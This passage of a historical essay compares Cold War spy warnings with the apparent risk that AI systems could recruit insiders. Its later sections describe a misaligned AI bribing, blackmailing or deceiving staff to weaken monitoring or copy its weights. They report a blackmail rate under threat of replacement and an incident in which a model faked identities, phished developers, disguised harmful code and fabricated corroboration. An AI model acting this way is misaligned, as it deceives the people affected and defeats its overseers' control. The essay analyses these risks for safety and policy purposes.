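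Truman refused to settle the matter by opening the loyalty files. In a March 1950 letter (Truman Library, 1950), he argued that opening them would weaken the FBI, endanger informants and be unfair to innocent people. All three reasons were sound, though secrecy again helped McCarthy. According to *Secrecy*, a historical essay in the 1997 report of a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, truthful accusers were often disbelieved as much as reckless ones. McCarthy therefore also hurt the credibility of people like Bentley, who had known real agents.

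### Would the checks have caught Maclean, Hiss and White?

Negative vetting failed to catch Maclean, and positive vetting might have done better. Investigators who talked to his Cambridge contemporaries would probably have heard that he had been a communist. He could easily have claimed to have given it up, and they would have had to decide whether to believe him. Regular reports on conduct would have revealed his drinking in Cairo, but by then the codebreakers' evidence had already started the search for Homer.

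A search of FBI files would have been enough to raise suspicion about Hiss, because they contained Chambers's 1942 accusation. Interviews with friends and colleagues would probably have helped him, as Frankfurter's endorsement had in 1941. A mandatory check during the war would have forced somebody to read the file and make a decision, but the loyalty programme did not begin until a few months after he left government.

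Hoover had already warned the White House about White, so it did not need a new check to learn about him. A loyalty board would have had to weigh Bentley's second-hand evidence against the word of a famous official, and Remington's case suggests it might well have cleared White. The government could have dismissed White under the lower standard adopted in 1951, but it also used that standard to dismiss Service.

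Circulating a warning was also risky because it could reach other suspects. According to Time, Attorney General Brownell told senators in 1953 that an FBI report on Victor Perlo had reached Harold Glasser, another alleged member of the same spy ring, in late 1946. Perlo stayed at the Treasury until 27 March 1947, six days after Truman signed the loyalty order.

### Illustration: screening 100,000 employees

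The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government has 100,000 employees, 20 of whom are spies. It has an excellent test that flags 90 per cent of spies and only 1 per cent of innocent people. The test flags 18 spies, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 innocent employees. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is therefore 18 ÷ 1,018, or less than 2 per cent.

The government then investigates everyone the test flagged. This second check is independent of the first and clears 95 per cent of the innocent people, but also 20 per cent of the spies. About 50 innocent people and 14 spies remain under suspicion.

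Now suppose a courier defects and names 20 employees she says belonged to her network. She is mistaken about five of them.

| Method | Spies found | Innocent people accused | Chance that an accused person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Test and investigation | 14 | 50 | 22% |
| Courier's list | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The courier is wrong about a quarter of the names she gives, but her list is much more useful than the test because she accuses far fewer innocent people. The test flags 90 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of innocent employees, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 90. The courier names only about one innocent employee in 20,000, and her accusation multiplies the odds by about 15,000.

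Screening in practice could be much cruder than this. In a set of polygraph results that NSA has declassified, examiners flagged 641 of 1,147 employees, and the agency later judged 460 of those fit to stay. Another 111 lost their jobs or resigned, 67 of them for "sex deviations", the report's term.

A real courier would know only her own network, so she would probably miss more spies than the example assumes. Her accusation also deserves this much weight only if she worked with the people she names, which investigators can test by asking her about their meetings, homes and habits. McCarthy could not have passed such a test because he had no direct knowledge of the people he accused.

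## Since 1995: What opened archives show about the causes of delay

Early accounts of these cases relied heavily on memoirs, trials, congressional hearings and the recollections of retired officers, many of whom had reputations to protect. Four large bodies of records have become available since 1995. Using them, historians can now date most of the delays and compare their causes, though some arguments about guilt continue.

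### What became available

John Deutch, the Director of Central Intelligence, released the first Venona translations in July 1995. By August 1996, according to the volume Benson and Warner edited, about 2,900 Soviet messages were on the internet. The messages confirmed much of what Bentley and Chambers had said, but this evidence had reached investigators late. Meredith Gardner first read a message pointing to a source in the War Department in the spring of 1947, and the FBI had nobody working on the translations full-time until October 1948. By then Hiss had been out of government for almost two years.

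In Britain, The National Archives opened King's surviving MI5 file and Krivitsky's on 1 May 2002. Its catalogue entry *Walter J. KRIVITSKY, alias THOMAS* credits Krivitsky's information with identifying "at least one British spy", King. Once historians could read Jane Archer's report, they could separate what Krivitsky had told MI5 from what Levine and later journalists had added.

The KGB's archive remains closed, but Alexander Vassiliev, a KGB officer turned journalist, spent two years reading its files and taking detailed notes, according to the Wilson Center's *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and the Documentation of Soviet Intelligence Operations*. He used the notes for a book in 1999, and in 2009 the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, put scans and translations of them online. They are especially useful for dating Moscow's reaction to Bentley's defection, though outsiders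 cannot check them against the originals.

The notebooks also revived the argument about Hiss. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev (2009) titled the first chapter of *Spies* "Alger Hiss: Case Closed". Kisseloff, in *Was Hiss guilty?*, found the chapter "comprehensively unconvincing", and the essay *Alexander Vassiliev*, on the website that defends Hiss, argues that the notebooks contain relatively little about him. This dispute matters more for judging Hiss's guilt than for explaining the delay. Officials had an accusation against a man with access to secrets, and they needed to check it whether or not it was true. If Hiss was innocent, an inquiry in 1939 would have been far better for him than a perjury trial ten years later.

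The most recent large release came on 14 January 2025, as The Moscow Times' *United Kingdom Declassifies Confessions of 'Cambridge Five' Soviet Spies* (2025) reported. Dunton's *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* counts more than 100 MI5 files, including 21 on Philby, 22 on Cairncross and 22 on Anthony Blunt, an art historian who had spied for the Soviet Union while working for MI5 during the war. Philby made a partial confession in Beirut in January 1963 and admitted in conversation that he had told the Russians about Volkov.

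Cairncross told MI5 in February 1964 that Soviet intelligence had recruited him in 1936, soon after he joined the Foreign Office. That date makes it slightly more likely that Krivitsky's description of the "Imperial Council" source combined Cairncross with Maclean. But most of the highlights of the 2025 release concern events after 1951, so they are better evidence of how officials treated colleagues under suspicion than of why nobody looked for Maclean in 1940.

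### Five response times

The table applies the four dates to the five officials whose cases are best documented.

| Suspect | Warning received | Suspect identified | Access lost | Legal action | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 3 September 1939 | About 4 September 1939 | About 11 September 1939 | Charged 26 September 1939, sentenced 18 October | About 8 days |
| Maclean | Early February 1940 | Early May 1951 | 25 May 1951 | None | 11 years 3 months |
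| Hiss | 2 September 1939 | Same day | About the end of 1946 | Indicted December 1948, convicted January 1950 | About 7 years 3 months |
| White | 8 November 1945 | Same day | Spring 1946 (Treasury), 1947 (IMF) | None | About 6 months, or over a year including the IMF |
| Remington | November 1945 | Same month | Summer 1948 | Charged 1950, finally convicted January 1953 | More than 2½ years |

Some of these starting dates are debatable. If the Hiss case is counted from his accuser's first FBI interview in May 1942, the response still took about four and a half years. King's figure would change most, to more than seventeen months, if counted from what SIS knew about Pieck in March 1938.

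Maclean's case is the only one in which most of the delay came before identification. Investigators took more than eleven years to identify him and lost him about three weeks later. With Hiss, White and Remington, officials had the name from the start, so the whole delay came after identification. Better detective work could have shortened the search for Maclean, but it would not have made officials decide what to do about the other three.

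Hiss and White left for other jobs, and Maclean fled. Only King and Remington had their access taken away, and a loyalty board later cleared Remington. The figures for Hiss and White may therefore understate how long the government would have left them in place.

### Vague clues, missing proof and doubtful witnesses

Krivitsky's vague description of Maclean explains a good part of the delay. In June 1956 a Foreign Office spokesman, quoted in The Press, said that officials had investigated at the time but that the information was "too weak to point to anybody". The surviving record contains little sign of an investigation, apart from the suspicion that Archer and Liddell apparently had of Colville Barclay. Vague clues are a better excuse for a failed search than for one that hardly began. Vagueness does not explain the delay in the cases of Hiss, White and Remington, whose accusers named them,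 though it helps explain why Jack Hooper's earlier information about Pieck did not lead SIS to King.

A lack of corroboration explains the outcomes in court better than it explains the delays. Prosecutors could not convict Hiss without the papers or Remington without his former wife's evidence, and they never had enough to charge White. Imprisoning King also required proof, but the Foreign Office sent him on leave without it around 11 September 1939, several days before Conrad Parlanti came forward with independent evidence.

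Benson and Warner argue that until the government had evidence it could use in court, it could do little about the people Bentley named except corroborate her story and limit their access to secrets. Limiting access would have been enough for a short response time. Instead, Truman sent White to the IMF. According to a White House memorandum of August 1948, which Benson and Warner reprint, Remington had moved to the Council of Economic Advisers and then to the Commerce Department. The council did not exist when Bentley named him, so he got both posts after her warning.

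As an explanation for delay, distrust of the witness fits Hiss's case best, since Chambers had withheld his documents and misled the FBI. But King lost his access in about a week, even though Valentine Vivian had equally strong doubts about Krivitsky. The FBI believed Bentley almost at once, yet neither White nor Remington was removed quickly.

Truman's staff were much more hostile to the American witnesses. According to the August 1948 memorandum of a meeting with Attorney General Tom Clark, the Justice Department was to make every effort to find out whether Chambers had committed perjury, and the White House would try to establish how much of Bentley's information the Soviet government could have obtained through official channels. They were trying to limit political damage in an election year, and the effort came too late to explain the delays. Hiss and White had already left government,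 and Remington was suspended that same summer.

In Maclean's case, Krivitsky's own caution may have mattered more, since coldspur believes he could have given clearer clues. But his caution did not prevent MI5 from tracing the leaked SIS paper.

### Friends, allies and the German threat

Trust in the accused explains much of the delay in Hiss's case. Berle asked Felix Frankfurter about him, and Frankfurter's good opinion outweighed the word of a stranger who seemed unbalanced. White's reputation probably made his appointment easier to defend. King had no such protection. Remington, a junior official, had none either, yet he kept working for more than two and a half years.

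In 1940 nobody had connected Maclean with Krivitsky's description, so nobody's good opinion of him could have stopped an inquiry. Officials may have found it hard to believe that any young diplomat of his background would spy. But Krivitsky's interrogators asked him about Barclay, a senior official's stepson who had been to Eton and Oxford, and if they suspected Barclay, they could imagine a traitor with that education. Personal indulgence mattered later, when Maclean's superiors treated his behaviour in Cairo as a medical problem.

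Goronwy Rees, who is not in the table, is a better example of social trust. An Oxford fellow who had passed gossip to Burgess in the late 1930s, he approached MI5 when Burgess disappeared in 1951. In coldspur's account, Guy Liddell brought Blunt to their first meeting. Rees later told Liddell and Dick White that Blunt was another conspirator, which they received coldly. Blunt confessed in April 1964, after MI5 had promised to take no action against him. Rees was a poor witness because he had kept quiet for more than ten years and had his own past to explain, but bringing one of Burgess's close friends to the interview was still a serious mistake.

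The wartime alliance with Moscow, a popular explanation, can explain only part of the delay. Germany did not invade the Soviet Union until 22 June 1941, sixteen months after Krivitsky described Maclean and more than twenty-one months after Chambers dined with Berle. During those months the Soviet Union was on friendly terms with Germany, which gave the British and American governments a strong reason to look for Soviet agents and helped speed up the action against King.

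After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the alliance with Moscow clearly mattered. The FBI had arrested Gaik Ovakimian, the senior Soviet intelligence officer in New York, that May, but the State Department let him go home in July. Roosevelt commuted the prison sentence of Earl Browder, the Communist leader, in May 1942. In December 1944 the Secretary of State insisted that the OSS return Soviet cipher papers it had bought from Finnish officers. Few officials would have wanted to reopen Chambers's story during these years. But the war was over by the time Bentley went to the FBI in November 1945, so the alliance cannot explain the delays over White and Remington.

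The priority given to Germany better explains what happened in London in 1940. In coldspur's view, MI5 had watched communists in a "gentlemanly" way even before the war and sought an arrest only if it caught someone in the act. That spring it also had to deal with internment and the threat of invasion. But MI5 did assign an able officer to question Krivitsky for four weeks, and comparing his answers with a distribution list would have taken less effort.

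### Information that stalled, leaked or stayed secret

Berle kept Chambers's information from the FBI, the clearest example of a warning that one office failed to pass to another. Agencies failed to share information in other cases too. In August 1943 the FBI received an anonymous letter in Russian that named Vassili Zarubin, then the senior Soviet intelligence officer in America, and ten of his colleagues. The FBI quickly decided that the letter was genuine but apparently gave no copies to other agencies until after the war. In 1947 Army codebreakers were reading messages about Soviet agents without knowing that a grand jury in New York was looking into Bentley's story.

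Poor communication also delayed the response to Hooper's information about Pieck and kept the Security Department from learning about Maclean's conduct in Cairo. It can't explain White's promotion, because Hoover wrote to the White House the day after Bentley began to talk. It also doesn't explain why nobody followed up Archer's report in the spring of 1940, because MI5 and SIS had interrogated Krivitsky together and both knew what he had said.

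Moles among those who received the warnings did most of their damage at the end of a case. Philby told Moscow about Bentley within two weeks, which gave her former agents time to destroy evidence, and in 1951 he helped Maclean escape. But SIS hired him only in the summer of 1940, and Blunt joined MI5 that July, so neither could have stopped an inquiry in the months just after Archer finished her report in March. No mole seems to have influenced Berle, and Philby did not make Truman keep White's nomination. Philby made it harder to prove that Bentley's agents had spied, but the government could still have moved them to other work.

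The secrecy of evidence explains even less of the delays. Venona played no part in the decisions about Hiss in 1939 or White in February 1946, because Gardner had not yet read the messages. Its secrecy affected prosecutions and public opinion, but it delayed only the response to Maclean, by a few weeks in May 1951 while MI5 watched him in the hope of finding evidence it could use in court.

### King and Maclean

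Krivitsky's warnings about King and Maclean, who both worked for the Foreign Office, reached British officials five months apart. Britain was at war with Germany and on bad terms with Moscow both times, so neither circumstance explains why Maclean's case moved more slowly. Officials had reservations about Krivitsky in September, but by January King's conviction had shown that he was worth listening to. If trust in him had been decisive, Maclean's case should have moved faster than King's.

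King's case still differed from Maclean's in two ways. Krivitsky had named King but, as coldspur puts it, "only hinted at" Maclean. King was also a temporary clerk who needed money, whereas Maclean was a cabinet minister's son with a promising career. Some historians emphasise the difference in clues and others the difference in class, but these two cases alone cannot show which mattered more.

The other cases help to separate the effect of a suspect's rank from that of a precise clue. SIS learned of Pieck's operation from Hooper well over a year before it had King's name, but did nothing useful with the information, even though the likely suspects were cipher clerks. Low rank therefore did not lead to a quick inquiry when the clues were vague. A name was not enough either, since Berle had Hiss's name for years. Remington's case tests the importance of class, because he was junior and Bentley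 named him, yet he also stayed in government for years. The FBI wanted to watch its suspects, while the Foreign Office could remove King without spoiling a larger investigation.

King's case moved quickly because the warning named him and reached his employer within a day, and because he was easy to replace. Krivitsky described Maclean without naming him, but MI5 could have done more to identify him.

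The Foreign Office also showed that it could act without identifying a suspect when Lord Halifax moved the rest of King's department to other jobs. Moving every young diplomat who matched Krivitsky's description would have been absurd, but officials could have made Maclean's spying harder, even without identifying him, by restricting who saw Committee of Imperial Defence papers and recording every borrower.

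### Class loyalty or thin evidence?

The British journalist Antonia Senior strongly criticizes the establishment in *Stalin's Apostles* (2026). Norton-Taylor (2026) reports in *The Soviet Network* that Senior describes a "chapocracy" whose complacency protected men who drank in the same clubs. Klehr (2026), in *The Untold Cost of the Cambridge Five*, calls the book "a searing indictment" of security chiefs who overlooked drunken fights, scandals and friendships with known security risks. He thinks it breaks no major new ground but adds significant detail about the people the spies betrayed.

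Norton-Taylor agrees that senior officials could not believe Cambridge graduates would betray their country, and adds that they feared the reaction in Washington. His best evidence is from December 1952, when Sir William Strang, the most senior official at the Foreign Office, suggested that the way to avoid embarrassment over Philby was "to let him slip away". Disbelief does not fully explain this, since officials suspected Philby and some preferred not to have him in court.

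Antony Percy puts more weight on politics in coldspur. He argues that many educated people in the 1930s saw communism as a noble cause and that this encouraged the authorities to indulge the left. He also thinks Roosevelt had some ideological sympathy for the Soviet Union. Benson and Warner explain Roosevelt's attitude more practically, saying that he wanted to strengthen Stalin against Hitler and did not want to antagonise him. Sympathy is a particularly weak explanation for the FBI's delays. Hoover was a lifelong enemy of communism, yet his bureau took nine months to interview Chambers after learning his name.

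Other historians stress that officials lacked evidence or staff. Quinlan's *Defection and Debriefing (II)* leaves open whether the clues to Maclean were conclusive enough, and Christopher Andrew, under whom Senior studied, has shown how few officers MI5 had. Senior writes that there was "never enough evidence to charge any" of the Cambridge spies. Norton-Taylor considers this too simple, but one of his examples partly supports her. In March 1952 officials told the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, that they could not prosecute Burgess and Maclean even if the two men came home.

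The Philby files also show how strongly MI5 could suspect someone without having proof. In December 1951 Helenus Milmo, a barrister and MI5 officer, questioned Philby in an interview whose transcript runs to eighty-nine pages. Philby often had no answer, but he admitted nothing. MI5 did not obtain what Dunton calls proof until 1962.

The two sides disagree partly because they are explaining different decisions. Thin evidence is a good reason not to prosecute, but class loyalty and embarrassment may explain why officials did not ask more questions or take other precautions. In the spring of 1940, a shortage of staff and the fact that nobody was responsible for the search explain more of the delay than friendship does, because there was no suspect for friends to protect. Friendship mattered much more once officials had to consider Hiss, Philby or Blunt by name. Shortage of staff cannot explain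 the delays over White and Remington, since the FBI assigned about 250 agents to Bentley's case.

### Forgotten false alarms and the effect of hindsight

Historians study these warnings because most of them turned out to be true. False warnings leave fewer traces, and historians write fewer books about them, so the famous cases cannot show how often officials were right to ignore an accusation.

Suppose a security service receives 1,000 accusations, of which 20 are true, and can investigate only 100. It chooses fairly well and investigates 12 of the true ones, so it ignores 8 true accusations and 892 false ones. Historians later write about the 8, and readers wrongly conclude that the service habitually dismissed good information. An accusation it investigated had a 12 per cent chance of being true, while one it ignored had less than a 1 per cent chance.

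The 2025 release includes two cases of a kind that the public rarely sees. MI5 interviewed the actor Dirk Bogarde in 1971 because a source had led it to think that Russian intelligence might have approached him, and it found no cause for suspicion. Police arrested Giuseppe Martelli, an Italian physicist, in 1963 with what looked like espionage equipment, but a court acquitted him. His acquittal shows that investigators could have a witness or suspicious objects and still fail to establish that somebody was a spy, though it does not prove that the suspicion was foolish.

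Some warnings that proved true also contained errors. The anonymous 1943 letter was right about most of the Soviet officers it named, but it also accused Zarubin of secretly working for Germany and Japan. A 1948 CIA memorandum suggests that the writer invented this accusation to make the Americans act against officials of an allied country. The FBI put little faith in it but accepted the rest of the letter. The accusation could have given others an excuse to dismiss the whole letter, just as the mistake about Eton and Oxford could have discredited Krivitsky's description of Maclean.

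Hindsight makes such mistakes harder to forgive, because the clues that fit the known outcome stand out and those that pointed elsewhere fade. Investigators who did not yet know the answer looked at Alexander Halpern, and apparently at Barclay, before they reached Maclean. Retelling can also make the story neater. The cloak that supposedly identified Maclean was already mentioned in The Press in June 1956, ten years before Flora Lewis's article, but that was five years after he had fled.

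A fairer test is whether officials could have taken a particular step without knowing whom it would expose. Without that knowledge, they could not have picked out Maclean from Krivitsky's description alone. But they could have traced the copies of the leaked SIS paper, and they could have asked Berle for his notes as soon as Chambers had mentioned the 1939 conversation to the FBI.

Because clues had sat in the files before Venona, mole hunters at the CIA and FBI privately resolved to investigate every defector's tip, according to Benson and Warner. Some of them, particularly at the CIA, then began to fear that Moscow was sending false defectors to mislead them. Benson and Warner note that this now seems unlikely, but American counter-intelligence spent much of the 1960s trying and failing to disprove it.

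## Evidence that AI systems could recruit people inside institutions

Krivitsky, Chambers and Bentley warned about moles whom human officers had recruited. Some AI researchers now worry that an AI system could also persuade, pay, deceive or pressure an employee or official into serving its aims against their own institution, perhaps without their realising it. The evidence that this could happen is still indirect, and comes mostly from persuasion experiments and from an incident in July 2026, when an AI model under test invented identities and tried to trick a software developer.

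### Why a system might turn to staff

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers a misaligned AI system, one that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The system works inside the company that built it, where many employees would talk to it regularly. Whatever its goal, the system could probably pursue it more easily with fewer restrictions, so it might seek weaker monitoring, wider access to the company's computers, or a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on an outside server. Security software would block many of these attempts, but some employees could grant an exception or switch the software off.

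Dassanayake and colleagues describe several ways to win an employee over, and most have parallels in the Soviet cases. King spied for money, and an AI system could promise an ambitious employee a large future reward. It could also blackmail somebody with secrets it found online or learned from that person. Deception alone might be enough. Pieck and Bentley both lied to agents about who was receiving the information they supplied. An AI system could similarly lie about the purpose of a request, or leave out the facts that would make an employee refuse.

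An employee might also help an AI system out of sympathy. If the system convinced them that its interests mattered morally and that the company's restrictions wronged it, they would believe they were doing the right thing, much as Maclean did. Dassanayake and colleagues take no position on whether AI systems have such interests, which is sensible because people can care about AI welfare without any system having manipulated them.

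Recruitment could also be slow. A system might do useful work for months, then cite that record when asking for more access. Several employees might come to argue on its behalf without doing anything that looked like betrayal. A courier like Bentley would probably have little to report, because there would be no secret meetings or stolen papers.

As evidence that AI models would try to manipulate people, Dassanayake and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. Researchers had designed these scenarios, so the figure does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that existing systems probably could not carry out an advanced manipulation attack, but that such attacks would probably succeed within a few years if companies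 did not prepare for them.

They provide less evidence about the recruiter's risk, which is that anyone who refuses can report the approach. Suppose a system approaches employees one at a time until one agrees or reports it. If each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing and a 1 in 20 chance of reporting, the chance that the system finds a recruit before anyone reports it is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05), or about 2 per cent. If it chooses its targets well enough to raise the chance of agreement to 1 in 50, the result is about 29 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why deception would be attractive, since an employee who notices nothing odd about a request has no reason to report it.

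### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have measured AI persuasion most carefully on political opinions and small donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political subject.

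The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
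| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still lost.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, which is worrying if the person being persuaded is responsible for guarding something.

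In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, more than three times as much as 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity did. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

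*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. A third group received neither form of persuasion.

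The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, the swing would be about 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features that steered people towards economic topics. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the arguments more often but were no more persuaded, so rarity alone doesn't explain the results. A passing remark is probably a weak argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing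 to keep using it.

An AI system used in a workplace might find openings more easily, because the employees who maintain its computers or monitor it would bring up access and security in conversation themselves. Velez and colleagues also deliberately kept their chatbot's instructions restrained, so a more forceful system might persuade more people, but at a higher risk of discovery.

Both experiments are weak evidence about recruitment because the participants had little at stake. They risked nothing by changing an opinion about British policy, and the donors gave away only part of a bonus they had just received. An employee who handed over secrets or turned off monitoring could lose a career or go to prison, and would have to hide it from colleagues. Skill at changing opinions may not carry over to recruitment. Pieck won King over with hospitality and money rather than a rapid series of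 facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also note earlier findings that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action.

On the other hand, averages could understate the danger. A recruiter needs only one suitable person, and the average response of thousands of volunteers is a poor guide to how the most persuadable employee in a company would respond. Moscow needed Maclean to stay loyal for years, but an AI system might need only one approval, which might take a minute. In that case, it matters less that the effects fade.

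### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a security challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, mistook a real open-source software project for part of the challenge. Anyone could read the project's code and propose changes, but a maintainer (a volunteer or developer) had to approve them.

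According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model looked up the people who ran the project, invented identities and proposed a change containing harmful code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the model emailed developers under false names to persuade them to accept the change. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas who was not involved in the test, noticed the harmful code and publicly warned the maintainer.

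The model denied the accusation, altered its earlier work to make it look harmless, and claimed that the harmful part was accidentally left over from private testing. It then posted as a second invented user, who claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), the model planned to delay this comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The model was fabricating corroboration, the kind of evidence investigators had badly wanted in the cases of King and Hiss.

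This nearly worked on Demir. He told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI and had begun to doubt his own conclusions, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with another AI model's help, and confirmed that it was harmful. The maintainer refused the change.

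If the maintainer had approved it, they would have been close to an unwitting AI-recruited insider, since they would have used a position of trust in the project to serve the model's aims. But the model's attempt to fool a stranger was brief, and it failed. The model was also trying to complete a task that AISI had given it, so the incident is better evidence that a model may deceive people to complete a task than that it will pursue a hidden goal of its own. AISI describes no attempt to win over its own staff. AISI, the two news outlets, Dassanayake and colleagues, and the two teams that studied persuasion report no confirmed case of an AI-recruited insider.

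AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from the single attempt on the software project. In some cases, a model left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and models in later runs found and reused accounts it had left behind.

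The activity began on 25 July, and AISI took about three days to detect it. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began checking the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI could act this quickly partly because it controlled the machines and did not have to decide whether to suspend a colleague. Demir, a stranger, had seen what was wrong and challenged the code while the model was still running. AISI published its account on 4 August, after reviewing more than 212,000 messages.

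AISI gives several reasons for caution. It had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model did not escape its test environment. It had also turned off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so the public cannot use the model in this form. Nobody had told the model not to deceive people. A mistake in the instructions sometimes made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, although the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had the information it needed. AISI found no resulting harm and could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the model. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by the time it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* on 1 October 2026, it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its work.

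AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the challenge in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, which weakens the case that it had simply misunderstood.

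Other companies' models gave similar results. In September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it on entirely simulated security challenges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model also created fake identities, and it attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

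## How institutions now handle reports about AI systems and compromised staff

Someone who suspects a colleague of serving an AI system's aims can report the suspicion to more places than Isaac Don Levine could in 1939, and the law protects some people who do. But lawmakers did not write the main rules with such a colleague in mind, so whether a rule applies depends on what the colleague has done.

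### Where a report could go

Most reports would start inside the company, with a manager, a security team or a hotline. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the person who used it. The act protects employees from retaliation only if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees may also report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority.

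Their report has to concern a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which the act limits to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A colleague who helped a model copy its weights to an outside server might create such a danger. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. One type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. This is the closest the act comes to addressing an AI that recruits an employee, but it describes only the model's conduct.

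The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office opened its own anonymous channel in November 2025. The directive also gives the accused a right to be heard, which matters because a mistaken report could end an innocent person's career. But the report must concern a breach of EU law. Disloyalty to an employer is not in itself a breach, though it might reveal one, since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks and keep the models secure.

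The main federal proposal in the United States is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The table applies the wording of these rules to three imaginary colleagues. The answers are inferences from the texts, and a court might disagree.

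| What the colleague does | California's AI act | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model's weights to an outside server for it | Probably, if the danger is catastrophic | Probably, as a security failure | Probably, as a security lapse |
| Turns off monitoring because the model asked | Possibly, especially if the model lied | Possibly, if the company has not managed the risk | Possibly, if the company ignores a serious danger |
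| Argues for weaker controls after months of talking to the model | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The third colleague is the hardest to report and perhaps the most likely to exist. An employee who worried about him could speak to a manager, but would have little legal protection if the manager reacted badly. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe somebody has broken the law. Anyone can go to the FBI, though an agent would probably ask what crime the colleague had committed.

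### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of its models' unintended actions, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, and OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. These cases give some idea of how quickly companies now notice trouble and how they respond, though none involved an accusation that a person was serving an AI system's aims.

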